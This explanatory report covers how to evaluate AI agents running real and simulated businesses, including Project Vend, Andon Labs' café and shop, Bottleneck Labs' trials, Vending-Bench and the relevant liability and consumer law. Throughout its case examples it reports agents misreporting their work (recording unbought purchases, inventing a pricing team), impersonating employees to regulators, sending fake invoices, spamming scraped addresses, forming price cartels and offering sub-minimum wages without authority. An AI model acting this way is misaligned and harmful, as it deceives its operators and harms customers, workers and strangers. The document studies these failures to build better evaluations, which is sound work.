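# Evaluating AI agents that run real businesses: competence, legal compliance and hidden harm

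## What it means for an AI agent to run a business

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as email, a web browser or a bank account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent reads the result of each action and chooses the next one, and it can continue for months. It runs a business when it makes the decisions that an owner or manager would otherwise make, such as what to sell, what price to charge, which suppliers to use and whom to hire.

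Since 2025, companies have put agents in charge of vending machines, a gift shop, a café and small online firms, with real money and real customers. Many of the best-known experiments come from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models by having them run businesses. A business run by an agent has the same obligations to its customers, its staff and the tax office as any other business, so an evaluation has to check whether it meets them as well as how much money it makes.

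### What the agent gets and what it decides

A model by itself produces only text. The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, turns that text into actions. It holds the instructions, connects the tools, stores the memory and sometimes starts helper agents. The agent needs stored memory because a few weeks of trading produce more text than fits in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. In Project Vend, Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic gave Claudius a web search tool, an email tool, a notebook for balances and cash-flow projections, a Slack channel for talking to customers, and control of the checkout prices.

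Scaffolds differ a lot. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, described a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with the founders of Andon Labs, Axel Backlund explained that the company gives every model the same simple scaffold in its simulations, because a model may happen to suit a particular scaffold.

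The agent also needs money, accounts and a goal. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent received a Mac mini with administrator rights, a live iPhone app with 61 users, a bank account holding $250, a virtual card with another $100, an email address, and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, was told to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details and ask for new tools if it needed them. Neither set of instructions mentions a legal duty, so the agent has to find out for itself about requirements such as a café's food permit, as Mona did.

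The agent's decisions cover most of a manager's job. In a post called *On Running a Real Business*, Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco gift shop Andon Market, described making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock, staff schedules and the website. In one week it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made consignment deals for art and changed the employees' schedule, all without prior human approval. When a checkout tool broke, it asked humans for help. This is the agent's own account of its independence, so it needs checking against the records.

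The operator is the person or company that deploys the agent and is legally responsible for the business. Andon Labs signed the shop's three-year lease, as PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reported, and formally employs its staff. An underpaid worker has a claim against Andon Labs, regardless of what Luna decided.

### One day in a small shop

The example below follows an AI agent through a day of running a shop with a food counter, two employees and a website. The day is a composite, but most of the mishaps in it happened to real agents.

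Before opening, the agent reads its notes, the overnight messages and the bank balance. Its later decisions that day depend on those notes being right. The AI agent Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A business loses takings through such an error, and a customer who followed the instructions has legally paid and may still have a claim to the goods.

Next the agent orders stock. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that call for fresh ones. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on other days Mona ordered the bread too late and the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. Ordering also carries a legal risk, because a shop that switches to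 a cheaper supplier without getting the ingredient list may be unable to warn a customer about an allergen.

An agent running a business also has to set prices. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free, even after a customer pointed this out. Other pricing mistakes can break the law, such as showing one price on the shelf and charging another at the till, advertising a "discount" from a price the shop never charged, or agreeing with a competitor to keep prices up. Andon Labs has seen agents form price cartels in a simulation where they compete.

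Customers start writing around midday. One offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the agent running one of the company's office vending machines announced a "Happy Hour", sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to supply a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later cancelled Happy Hour orders to avoid insolvency. That made commercial sense, but cancelling an accepted order can be a breach of contract. A court might well excuse the shop from delivering the Cybertruck because the price was an obvious mistake, but it might not excuse the shop from filling an order for cheap gummy bears.

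In the afternoon the agent writes next week's rota and messages the staff. If it schedules too few people for a busy Saturday, the business loses sales. Assigning too many hours, giving too little notice or messaging staff at eleven at night can break employment law. According to *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, the café's agent, Mona, often messaged baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Sweden. Whether any one message broke a rule would depend on the contract and the law on rest periods.

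A customer then returns a faulty lamp. If the agent refunds everyone who asks, more people hear about it and ask, and the shop runs out of money. If it refuses a refund that the law requires, or promises one and never pays, the shop keeps money it owes the customer.

There is also a letter from the city about the outdoor tables, and the shop could lose them for the summer if it misses a deadline. Mona obtained its outdoor seating permit, but PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Even if an application succeeds, the operator may have to explain an agent's false statement.

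At closing time the agent does the books and writes notes for the next morning. Lichtenberg reported that an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a Fortune conference recorded items as procured when it had not bought them, then ordered everything the night before the event. In a shop, a false entry like this would end up in the accounts and then in the tax return.

### Why a test of separate tasks does not settle the matter

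An evaluator could test each of these steps separately, by asking the agent to write to a supplier, price an item or answer a refund request. The Decoder pointed out that the tasks in the first vending simulation are ordinary but become challenging in combination.

One reason is that even a low error rate produces mistakes over a long run. Suppose an agent handles 99% of its steps correctly and its errors are independent of each other. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is about 37%. Over the roughly 2,000 interactions of a single run in that simulation, the chance is about two in a billion. Every agent will therefore make mistakes, so its success depends on noticing and repairing them. Claudius, for example, announced a plan to abolish its discount codes but was offering them again within days. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the café agent's repeated over-ordering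 to its context window, because the agent has no trace of an old order once it drops out of the window. An exam that tested single decisions could miss this problem, since no one order of napkins would look absurd on its own.

Duties also fall due long after the decisions that created them. Wages are due at the end of the month, tax at the end of the quarter, and a permit renewal the next spring. At Andon Market, Luna wrote a policy on lateness and then lost track of it while an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), someone had to remind the agent of its own rules before it acted. A test of whether Luna could write a good attendance policy would not have revealed this failure.

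Unlike exam questions, the people an AI agent deals with in business adapt to its behavior. A customer who gets a discount by pleading will plead again and tell colleagues. Wall Street Journal reporters talked the AI running a vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs counted several attempts to trick its agents on most days at every site.

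The last difficulty is that an agent can raise its score by breaking rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. When email providers blocked the mass mailings of one agent, running Qwen 3.8, it began sending strangers invoices, which totaled more than $12,000, for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. None of the seven agents earned any revenue, so if a single recipient had paid by mistake, Qwen would have ranked first by revenue.

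### The four questions

An evaluation of an agent that runs a business therefore has to determine whether the business does well, whether it obeys the law, whether it harms anyone in hidden ways, and how much of the result the agent caused.

Revenue alone doesn't show how well an agent runs a business. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the model equal or exceed revenue. Profit also needs a baseline. A profit of $10,000 can be judged only against the result that a simple rule, a human or inaction would produce in the same setting. For the current vending simulation, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in a year.

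To answer the legal question, the evaluator needs a duty list, which sets out in writing each legal obligation that applies to the business and a check that shows whether the business met it. A violation is an act or omission that breaches an item on the list. Outside approval is only limited evidence of compliance. The Stockholm café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, but its agent impersonated employees in letters to the city, which a labour inspector has no particular reason to look into. Evaluators can also make compliance a gate, meaning that the business must comply to pass, whatever its profit.

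Hidden harm is damage to a customer, worker, supplier or stranger that appears in neither the accounts nor complaints. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, an agent running Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and spammed them. One user complained publicly, so an evaluator who counted complaints would have recorded one annoyed person and missed the hundreds who deleted the message or perhaps answered it hoping for a job.

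The remaining question is attribution, or how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the scaffold, human help, the market or luck. Humans reviewed and carried out Luna's decision to dismiss the late employee, as Pandey noted in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026), although headlines called it the first firing by an AI. Such help can make an agent look more capable than it is, and a poor scaffold can make it look less capable. Anthropic thought that many of Claudius's mistakes happened because it lacked better instructions and business tools. To separate these causes, an evaluator needs an intervention log, a record of everything humans did for or to the business during the test.

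### Three sources of evidence

In a simulated business, software simulates the customers, suppliers and market. The evaluator can run the same year again with another model, repeat it to see how much the results vary, and add dishonest suppliers or failed deliveries, all without losing real customers' money. But the simulation includes only what its designers thought of. In the first vending simulation, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business. The software had no option for closing and kept deducting the daily fee of $2, which the agent then reported to the FBI as cybercrime. The designers had not programmed the FBI to reply, and the agent's messages grew more and more frantic. The episode is some evidence of how the model behaves, but it also reflects the limits of the simulation, since a real manager could have cancelled the contract or phoned someone.

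A live trial puts the agent in a business with real money and real outsiders, such as reporters with time to spare, city officials who require paperwork, and baristas who know that eggs explode in a high-speed oven. It is the only one of the three in which real permits and employment contracts are at stake. But it takes place in one location over one period, so it can't be rerun under the same conditions, and outsiders are harmed when the agent misbehaves. The customers may also be unusual. Those in AI companies' offices try to fool the agent far more often than ordinary shoppers would, and Andon Labs accepts that this makes the trial less realistic. Parts of a live trial can even be staged. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge.

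The third source is an audit of the bank statements, the intervention log and the transcript, which is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and visible reasoning. An audit can expose things that customers cannot see. For example, when somebody asked one vending agent who set its prices, it named four members of a pricing team. The reply looks ordinary, but in the reasoning just before it, the agent had noted that it had no names to give and then made some up.

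Transcripts are long, so Andon Labs has other AI models read them, first in short overlapping sections as the agent works and later in much larger ones. The company acknowledges that a short section often doesn't show whether the agent is telling the truth. Even with the whole transcript, an auditor may struggle to determine whether the agent lied about a late order or no longer had the facts in its context window. Transcripts also don't show what happened to people who never wrote back.

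### From the first simulation to fifteen companies

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench, the first vending simulation, in February 2025. By the end of March 2025, Claudius was running the shop in Anthropic's office, and by late August Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI and technology companies. By December 2025, according to Rude Vulture, Anthropic's project had spread to New York, London and the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Andon Labs presented Andon Market on 9 April 2026, and Andon Café in Stockholm went live on 18 April, as Business Today (2026) reported. Bottleneck Labs followed its 24-hour trial of a single agent with a 72-hour trial of seven, published on 5 September 2026. On 30 November, the fifteen online companies in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) opened. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three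 models ran five companies each for 77 hours. Andon Labs published the outcome on 5 December 2026.

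## Turning the business's legal duties into checks

An AI agent can order stock, hire a barista and apply for a permit, but it is not a legal person, so it cannot own anything, be sued or be ordered by a court to pay. The operator is legally responsible for its acts. A duty list for an agent-run business is therefore a list of the operator's duties, which the agent meets or breaches on the operator's behalf.

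### Who answers for the agent

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is probably the best-known decision on who pays when a company's AI gets something wrong, although the AI was a chatbot that only answered questions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page on which the airline ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within the week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

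Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

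Poor evidence also weakened Air Canada's case. It relied on its contract terms without producing them, and it didn't say what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. An operator that cannot produce its agent's messages could lose for the same reason.

As Business Law Today pointed out, the tribunal is not a court, so its ruling is at most persuasive elsewhere. US law is firmer on contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no human knew of or reviewed the terms.

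Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil suit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is broad enough to include any agent that runs a shop.

The law firm Baker Botts described the prohibition as narrow. If an agent picks a lamp for a San Francisco shop and the lamp burns a customer, the shop's operator cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent chose it unaided. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the operator can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the fault, or blame the manufacturer. The customer still has to prove the rest of the case. The operator might also argue that an agent's unpredictability breaks the chain of causation,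 but Herbosch (2025) disputes this in *Liability for AI Agents*.

It remains unsettled whether the company that built the model should share the bill. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that few precedents exist, and that both the developer and the business using a model shape what it does. Members of Congress have put forward several answers:

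- The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties as well as attorneys general sue developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A business that deploys the AI could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without authorization. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that the business could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent.
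- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by agents that covers operators as well as developers, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported. Hawley's plan, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), was to make firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.
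- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, described, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. They could win even against a developer that took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.
- The SAFE AI Act is mainly about safety rules for the most advanced models, as the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) sets out. Its sponsors released draft text on 2 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

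All four were still proposals in early December 2026. For now, an evaluator should assume the operator is responsible for everything, and should record the model version, the instructions and every human change to the scaffold. AB 316 lets defendants argue about who was at fault, and those records would be the evidence.

### The main duties and their tests

A check has to use the legal test, because an evaluator's sense of what is improper will often be stricter or looser than the law. The rules below are a selection from US and European law, and a list for an actual evaluation would need input from a local lawyer.

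**Deceptive claims and refunds.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, even if the seller didn't mean to deceive. Some rules are precise enough for a script to check. When a shop in the EU announces a price reduction, the "before" price must generally be the lowest it charged in the previous 30 days, so the evaluator only needs the price history. An FTC rule requires online sellers to ship orders within the time they promised, or within 30 days if they promised none. A seller that can't must let the customer choose between waiting and a refund. EU customers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, a right US federal law doesn't generally provide.

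**Price-fixing.** Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices. Two cafés can legally arrive at the same price for a latte by watching each other's menus, but they break the law if one emails the other to propose a common price and the other accepts, even if neither ever charges it. Agents have formed cartels in simulation, so the evaluator should keep every message between the agent and a competitor. It is harder to judge a case in which two shops' agents run on the same model and settle on the same price without any contact.

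**Unsolicited email.** The US CAN-SPAM Act allows marketing email without consent if the sender and subject line are truthful and the message is identified as an advertisement. The email must also include a postal address and a way to opt out, and the sender must honour opt-out requests within 10 business days. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone sends marketing email to an individual, except when a business is advertising similar products to its existing customers. The agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial that emailed job seekers from Hacker News could in principle have done so lawfully in the US, but the same email to someone in Berlin would probably have been illegal.

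**Invoices.** An EU directive bans marketing that includes an invoice giving consumers the false impression that they have ordered something. The ban applies even if nobody falls for it, but it protects only consumers, so a business that gets such an invoice has to rely on other rules. In the US, the FTC can act against a deceptive invoice, but the crime of wire fraud requires intent to defraud. That requirement could matter for the fake invoices in the Bottleneck Labs trial, which no human had asked for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Stanciuc quoted, warned that current law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. A duty list should therefore record the act and leave the question of intent to a lawyer.

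**Wages and hiring.** Employers must pay the highest of the city, state and federal minimum wages that apply at the workplace. In hiring, New York City's law on automated employment decision tools applies when a tool's score or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The employer then needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The audit compares selection rates. If an agent shortlists 10 of 40 women and 20 of 50 men, the rates are 25% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. The city sets no passing ratio, but US federal guidelines generally treat anything under 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which is relevant to a San Francisco shop whose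 agent picks its staff.

**Personal data.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a café with three employees as well as to a bank, but California's main privacy act exempts most small businesses. Under GDPR, a business that leaks customer data must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If only the operator's agent has read the warning email, it isn't obvious when the 72 hours start.

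**Food and product safety.** A café in the EU must be able to tell customers which of 14 listed allergens are in its food, even if the food is unpackaged. The evaluator can compare each delivery's ingredient list with the café's allergen sheet for that day. US retailers of most consumer goods must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

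**Permits.** The usual check compares the date the business got its permit with the date it began the activity that requires one. A shop in California needs a seller's permit before its first sale, and an EU food business must register its premises with the authorities. The evaluator should also read the application, since an agent can get a permit on time by making false statements.

**Tax.** In California, a shop that files quarterly must usually send in its sales tax return by the end of the month after the quarter ends. It must file even if it sold nothing, which an agent with no revenue could easily overlook.

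### Writing one item

Each item on the list needs six entries: a trigger, a required act, a deadline, the evidence, a severity grade and the name of the person who decides doubtful cases. The FTC's shipping rule is a convenient example.

The trigger is the event that brings the duty into force, in this case an online order that the shop will not ship by the promised date. The evaluator should define it using data that exists whether or not the agent notices the problem, such as the order date and the courier's scan. If the trigger were "the agent learns that an order is late", an agent that never checked its orders would pass every time.

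The shop must offer the customer a choice between waiting and a refund. An apology or store credit doesn't count. The deadline is the promised shipping date, or day 30 if the shop didn't promise one.

The evidence should come from outside the agent wherever possible. The offer can be checked against the email in the customer's inbox or the mail server's log, and a refund against the bank statement. A "refund sent" entry in the agent's notes doesn't prove that the refund was sent, because agents have recorded purchases they never made.

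The evaluator sets the severity of each breach before the trial, based on how badly it could hurt someone and whether anyone could undo the harm. The size of the fine is a poor guide. A late refund of $12 is minor, but a missing allergen warning on a sandwich is serious even if the customer who bought it has no allergy.

Finally, the list names a person to decide doubtful cases. This person should be a lawyer who knows the field and has no stake in the result, which excludes the model's developer and usually the operator's staff. Naming the lawyer in advance stops the evaluator from looking for a more favorable opinion afterwards.

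The lawyer's main job is to sort findings into clear and contested breaches. A marketing email without a postal address is a clear breach in the US, and software can detect it. The cancelled Happy Hour orders are contested because a court might excuse only some of the cancellations. The evaluator should report contested findings separately, with the reasons on each side. Counting them as clear breaches would overstate the agent's lawbreaking, but omitting them would reward an agent for staying in legal grey areas.

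Some conduct is lawful but unfair. An agent might let a small supplier spend two days on a quote for an order it doesn't plan to place, or refuse to take back an unworn black dress after a funeral because the posted policy says no returns. The evaluator should record such conduct separately from legal violations, because it does damage and an agent with a strong incentive to make money may engage in it often.

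### The onion contract

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its report on the second phase of the office-shop experiment, describes two incidents that illustrate this. In one, an engineer asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, a second agent that Anthropic had made Claudius's chief executive, responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 lb at $0.65 per pound, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $260, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. Another member of staff then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

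It is doubtful that the act bans this contract, although Anthropic said that it specifically does. The act prohibits onion futures made on or subject to the rules of a "board of trade", meaning an organised exchange, and a Slack conversation between two agents and an engineer is not an exchange.

The deal may still have been illegal for another reason. The engineer had asked to buy onions for later delivery at a fixed price, which is an ordinary forward contract, common among farmers and food companies. Under Seymour Cash's version, the shop would not deliver any onions. A contract that only pays out price differences can count as a swap, and US commodities law bars most individuals and small businesses from entering into swaps outside a regulated exchange. The shop could reply that regulators don't treat ordinary consumer price locks, such as a household's fixed price for heating oil, as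 swaps, but the heating oil supplier actually delivers the oil. A commodities lawyer would have to decide, so the item belongs among the contested ones.

Any contract that fixes a price now and leaves delivery or payment for later is a better trigger for a duty-list item than the Onion Futures Act by name. An item that named the Act would be nearly useless, since few agents will ever be asked about onions again. The broader trigger would also cover coffee beans and the gold bars that other Anthropic staff tried to buy below market value.

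### The security job

In the other incident, an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and opened wage negotiations at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius replied that the CEO would need to approve the matter.

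The rate is easy to check. In the second half of 2025, the minimum wage was $16.50 an hour in California and $19.18 in San Francisco, where Claudius had its first shop. An employee working ten hours a week there would have been underpaid by $91.80 a week. The federal minimum was $7.25, so an evaluator who checked only federal law would have passed the offer. The employee's consent would have made no difference, because in California a worker who agrees to less than the minimum can still claim the rest.

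But an employer breaks the minimum wage law by underpaying for work, and nobody worked. An evaluator should therefore record an attempted breach that a human stopped. Claudius's lack of authority to hire is a separate matter, because the operator set that limit, not the law. If the employee had worked a shift anyway, the operator might well have owed wages for it.

| Entry | Onion contract | Security job |
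|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent proposes a price now for goods that someone will deliver or settle later | The agent proposes paid work to anyone |
| Required act | Agree to deliver the goods, or get a lawyer's approval for a cash settlement | Offer and pay at least the highest minimum wage that applies |
| Deadline | Before the agent commits the business | Before the offer goes out, and again on payday |
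| Evidence | Messages, contract terms, the lawyer's approval | The offer, hours worked, payslips, the legal rates on that date |
| Severity | Moderate, because the sum is small and the parties can cancel | Serious, because a worker loses pay |
| Who decides doubtful cases | A commodities lawyer | An employment lawyer, for example on whether the person is an employee |
| Finding | Contested, and no contract resulted | Clear on the rate, but no work took place |

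In both incidents a colleague caught the problem, so the evaluator should log the correction as an intervention and give the agent no credit for it. Both agents backed down once someone told them the rule, which is also worth recording, although in most small shops nobody would have been there to tell them.

### What a list misses

No list will contain every duty. Before Claudius offered anyone a job, it asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no idea who they were. If it had accused the wrong person in a Slack channel, the operator might have faced a defamation claim, and few people would think to include defamation on a duty list for a snack fridge. To find missing duties, the evaluator can have a lawyer read a random sample of the transcript without the list and note anything that looks wrong. The evaluator then adds the new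 items and rechecks every transcript in full, including those of agents tested earlier, so that later agents don't face a stricter test.

Duties also change with place and date. Anthropic had Claudius open shops in New York and London, where different wage, tax and allergen rules apply. San Francisco usually raises its minimum wage every July, so a wage that was legal in June may be too low a month later. An online company can owe duties in a new country because a customer there placed an order. The evaluator therefore needs a dated list of duties for each location, and a rule for adding a list when the agent starts selling somewhere new.

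The hardest breaches to find are failures to act. A reviewer can find a fake invoice by searching the agent's transcript, but a forgotten tax return leaves no trace there. The evaluator therefore has to work from a calendar, listing each duty that fell due and looking for proof that somebody met it. If 40 duties fell due and there is proof for 33, the other seven need investigation. Some may be breaches. Others may be duties that a human quietly met, such as a tax return that an accountant filed, and those belong in the intervention log.

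Reports should give the number of duties that fell due alongside the number of breaches, because very few duties may fall due in a short trial. Neither the Bottleneck Labs businesses nor those in MMM-Bench ran long enough to reach a first quarterly tax return. If a customer opts out of marketing email on the last afternoon of a trial, the operator must still honour the request, and the deadline can fall up to two weeks after the agent stops running.

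## Building a simulated business

A simulation can run through months of trading in a few hours, so one that includes a tax office can cover the quarterly tax return, which a three-day trial never reaches. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes Andon Labs' first simulation, which consists of one vending machine, its suppliers and its customers.

### How Vending-Bench works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine, which has six slots for small items and six for large ones. It can read and send email, search the web, and check its bank balance and storeroom stock. For physical work, it instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper and can fill the machine, collect the cash, set the prices and count the stock. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, or roughly 20,000 words. It has to keep anything older in a notepad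 or one of two databases.

Time passes only when the agent acts. Each use of a tool moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool, and one tool skips to the next day. Every morning the software reports what sold and whether new email has come in. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

To get stock, the agent searches for wholesalers near its address and emails them. If the email address belongs to a real wholesaler, the software looks up that company's products on the web, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes a reply in the company's place. An order has to name the products, the quantities, the delivery address and an account to charge. The goods reach the storeroom a few days later, and the agent gets an email saying they have arrived.

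The agent's score is its net worth at the end, which is the sum of the cash in the bank, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold stock at its wholesale price.

### One day's sales

The simulation has no individual shoppers. Once a day, a formula calculates how much of each product sold. It uses three numbers that GPT-4o makes up for the product and the software then keeps: a reference price, the base sales per day, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Backlund and Petersson give the rule in words. The simplest formula that fits their description is:

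sales = base sales × [1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price] × weekday × month × weather × variety + random noise

The variety factor rewards a good range of products and penalises an excessive one, but it never cuts sales by more than half. The software rounds the result and limits it to the number of items in the machine.

The paper does not give the factors, so the numbers in this example are invented. A can of cola has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 8 cans a day and an elasticity of −1.5. The agent charges $2.40 on a sunny Saturday in June.

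| Step | Change | Cans |
|---|---|---|
| Base sales | | 8.0 |
| Price 20% above the reference price | × 0.70 | 5.6 |
| Saturday | × 1.25 | 7.0 |
| June | × 1.10 | 7.7 |
| Sunshine | × 1.20 | 9.2 |
| Slightly too many products in the machine | × 0.90 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | − 0.6 | 7.7 |
| Rounding | | 8 |
| Only six cans in the machine | | 6 |

The agent takes in $14.40. If it paid $1.10 per can, it has made $7.80 before the daily fee and missed another $2.60 by not refilling the machine. The next morning's report lists the six sales but not the two it missed, so the agent has to work out that it ran short.

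With a full machine, the agent would have made $10.40 that day at $2.40 a can, and $9.90 at $2.00. Averaged over many days, the best price for this can is about $2.22, halfway between its cost and $3.33, the price at which nobody would buy it. The weekday, season and weather change how many cans sell but not the best price, so an agent that knows the form of the rule could find that price from its average sales at just two prices.

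### What the first runs found

In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. For a human baseline, one person who had never seen the task played for five hours through a chat window and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, while the other seven models averaged less than the human. The comparison is rough and probably understates the human's ability, because the person got through only 67 simulated days, while one o3-mini run lasted 222.

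Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the daily sales of each product and noticed that weekends were busier, a pattern the human had missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

Most of the failures began with a trivial mistake. A supplier would confirm an order and give an arrival date, and the agent would assume on the morning of that date that the goods had come, although they might arrive later in the day. The helper agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. A person would have checked again that afternoon, but one o3-mini run instead got stuck typing out the names of its tools without calling them, for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping $272.50 without delivering the goods, which had already arrived, and sent it ultimatums with shorter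 and shorter deadlines, down to one second.

Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain why the models stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, but GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

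These results make it unlikely that long inputs alone caused the breakdowns. They are weaker evidence against forgetting as a cause, because an agent only starts to lose old messages once its memory is full. Andon Labs blamed forgetting for the Stockholm café's over-ordering.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs built the second version after operating real vending machines, and gave the simulation harder conditions. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or advertise one deal and deliver another, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can from the agent. Deliveries run late, suppliers the agent relies on go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

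It still starts with $500 and a $2 daily fee, but now runs for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance on the last day. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a good agent should let its stock run down in the final weeks. Under the instructions, the balance is the only thing that matters, which an evaluator should bear in mind when an agent refuses a refund.

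On 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had passed both with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of about $970 is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for GPT-6 Astra's average, so a few more runs could reverse the order.

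Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record-setting models up to September, and it rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the record would not reach the company's $63,000 estimate for a strong human strategy until 2031. Progress may not stay linear, though, and the estimate is hypothetical, since nobody has earned $63,000 in the simulation. Andon Labs took the most profitable product that any model had found, a family-size bag of Doritos, assumed that a good negotiator could halve the supplier's price, and allowed 60 days to learn how to stock the machine. That gave about $206 a day for the remaining ten months. The first version of the simulation instead used a real person's result as its human baseline, but that person was a beginner.

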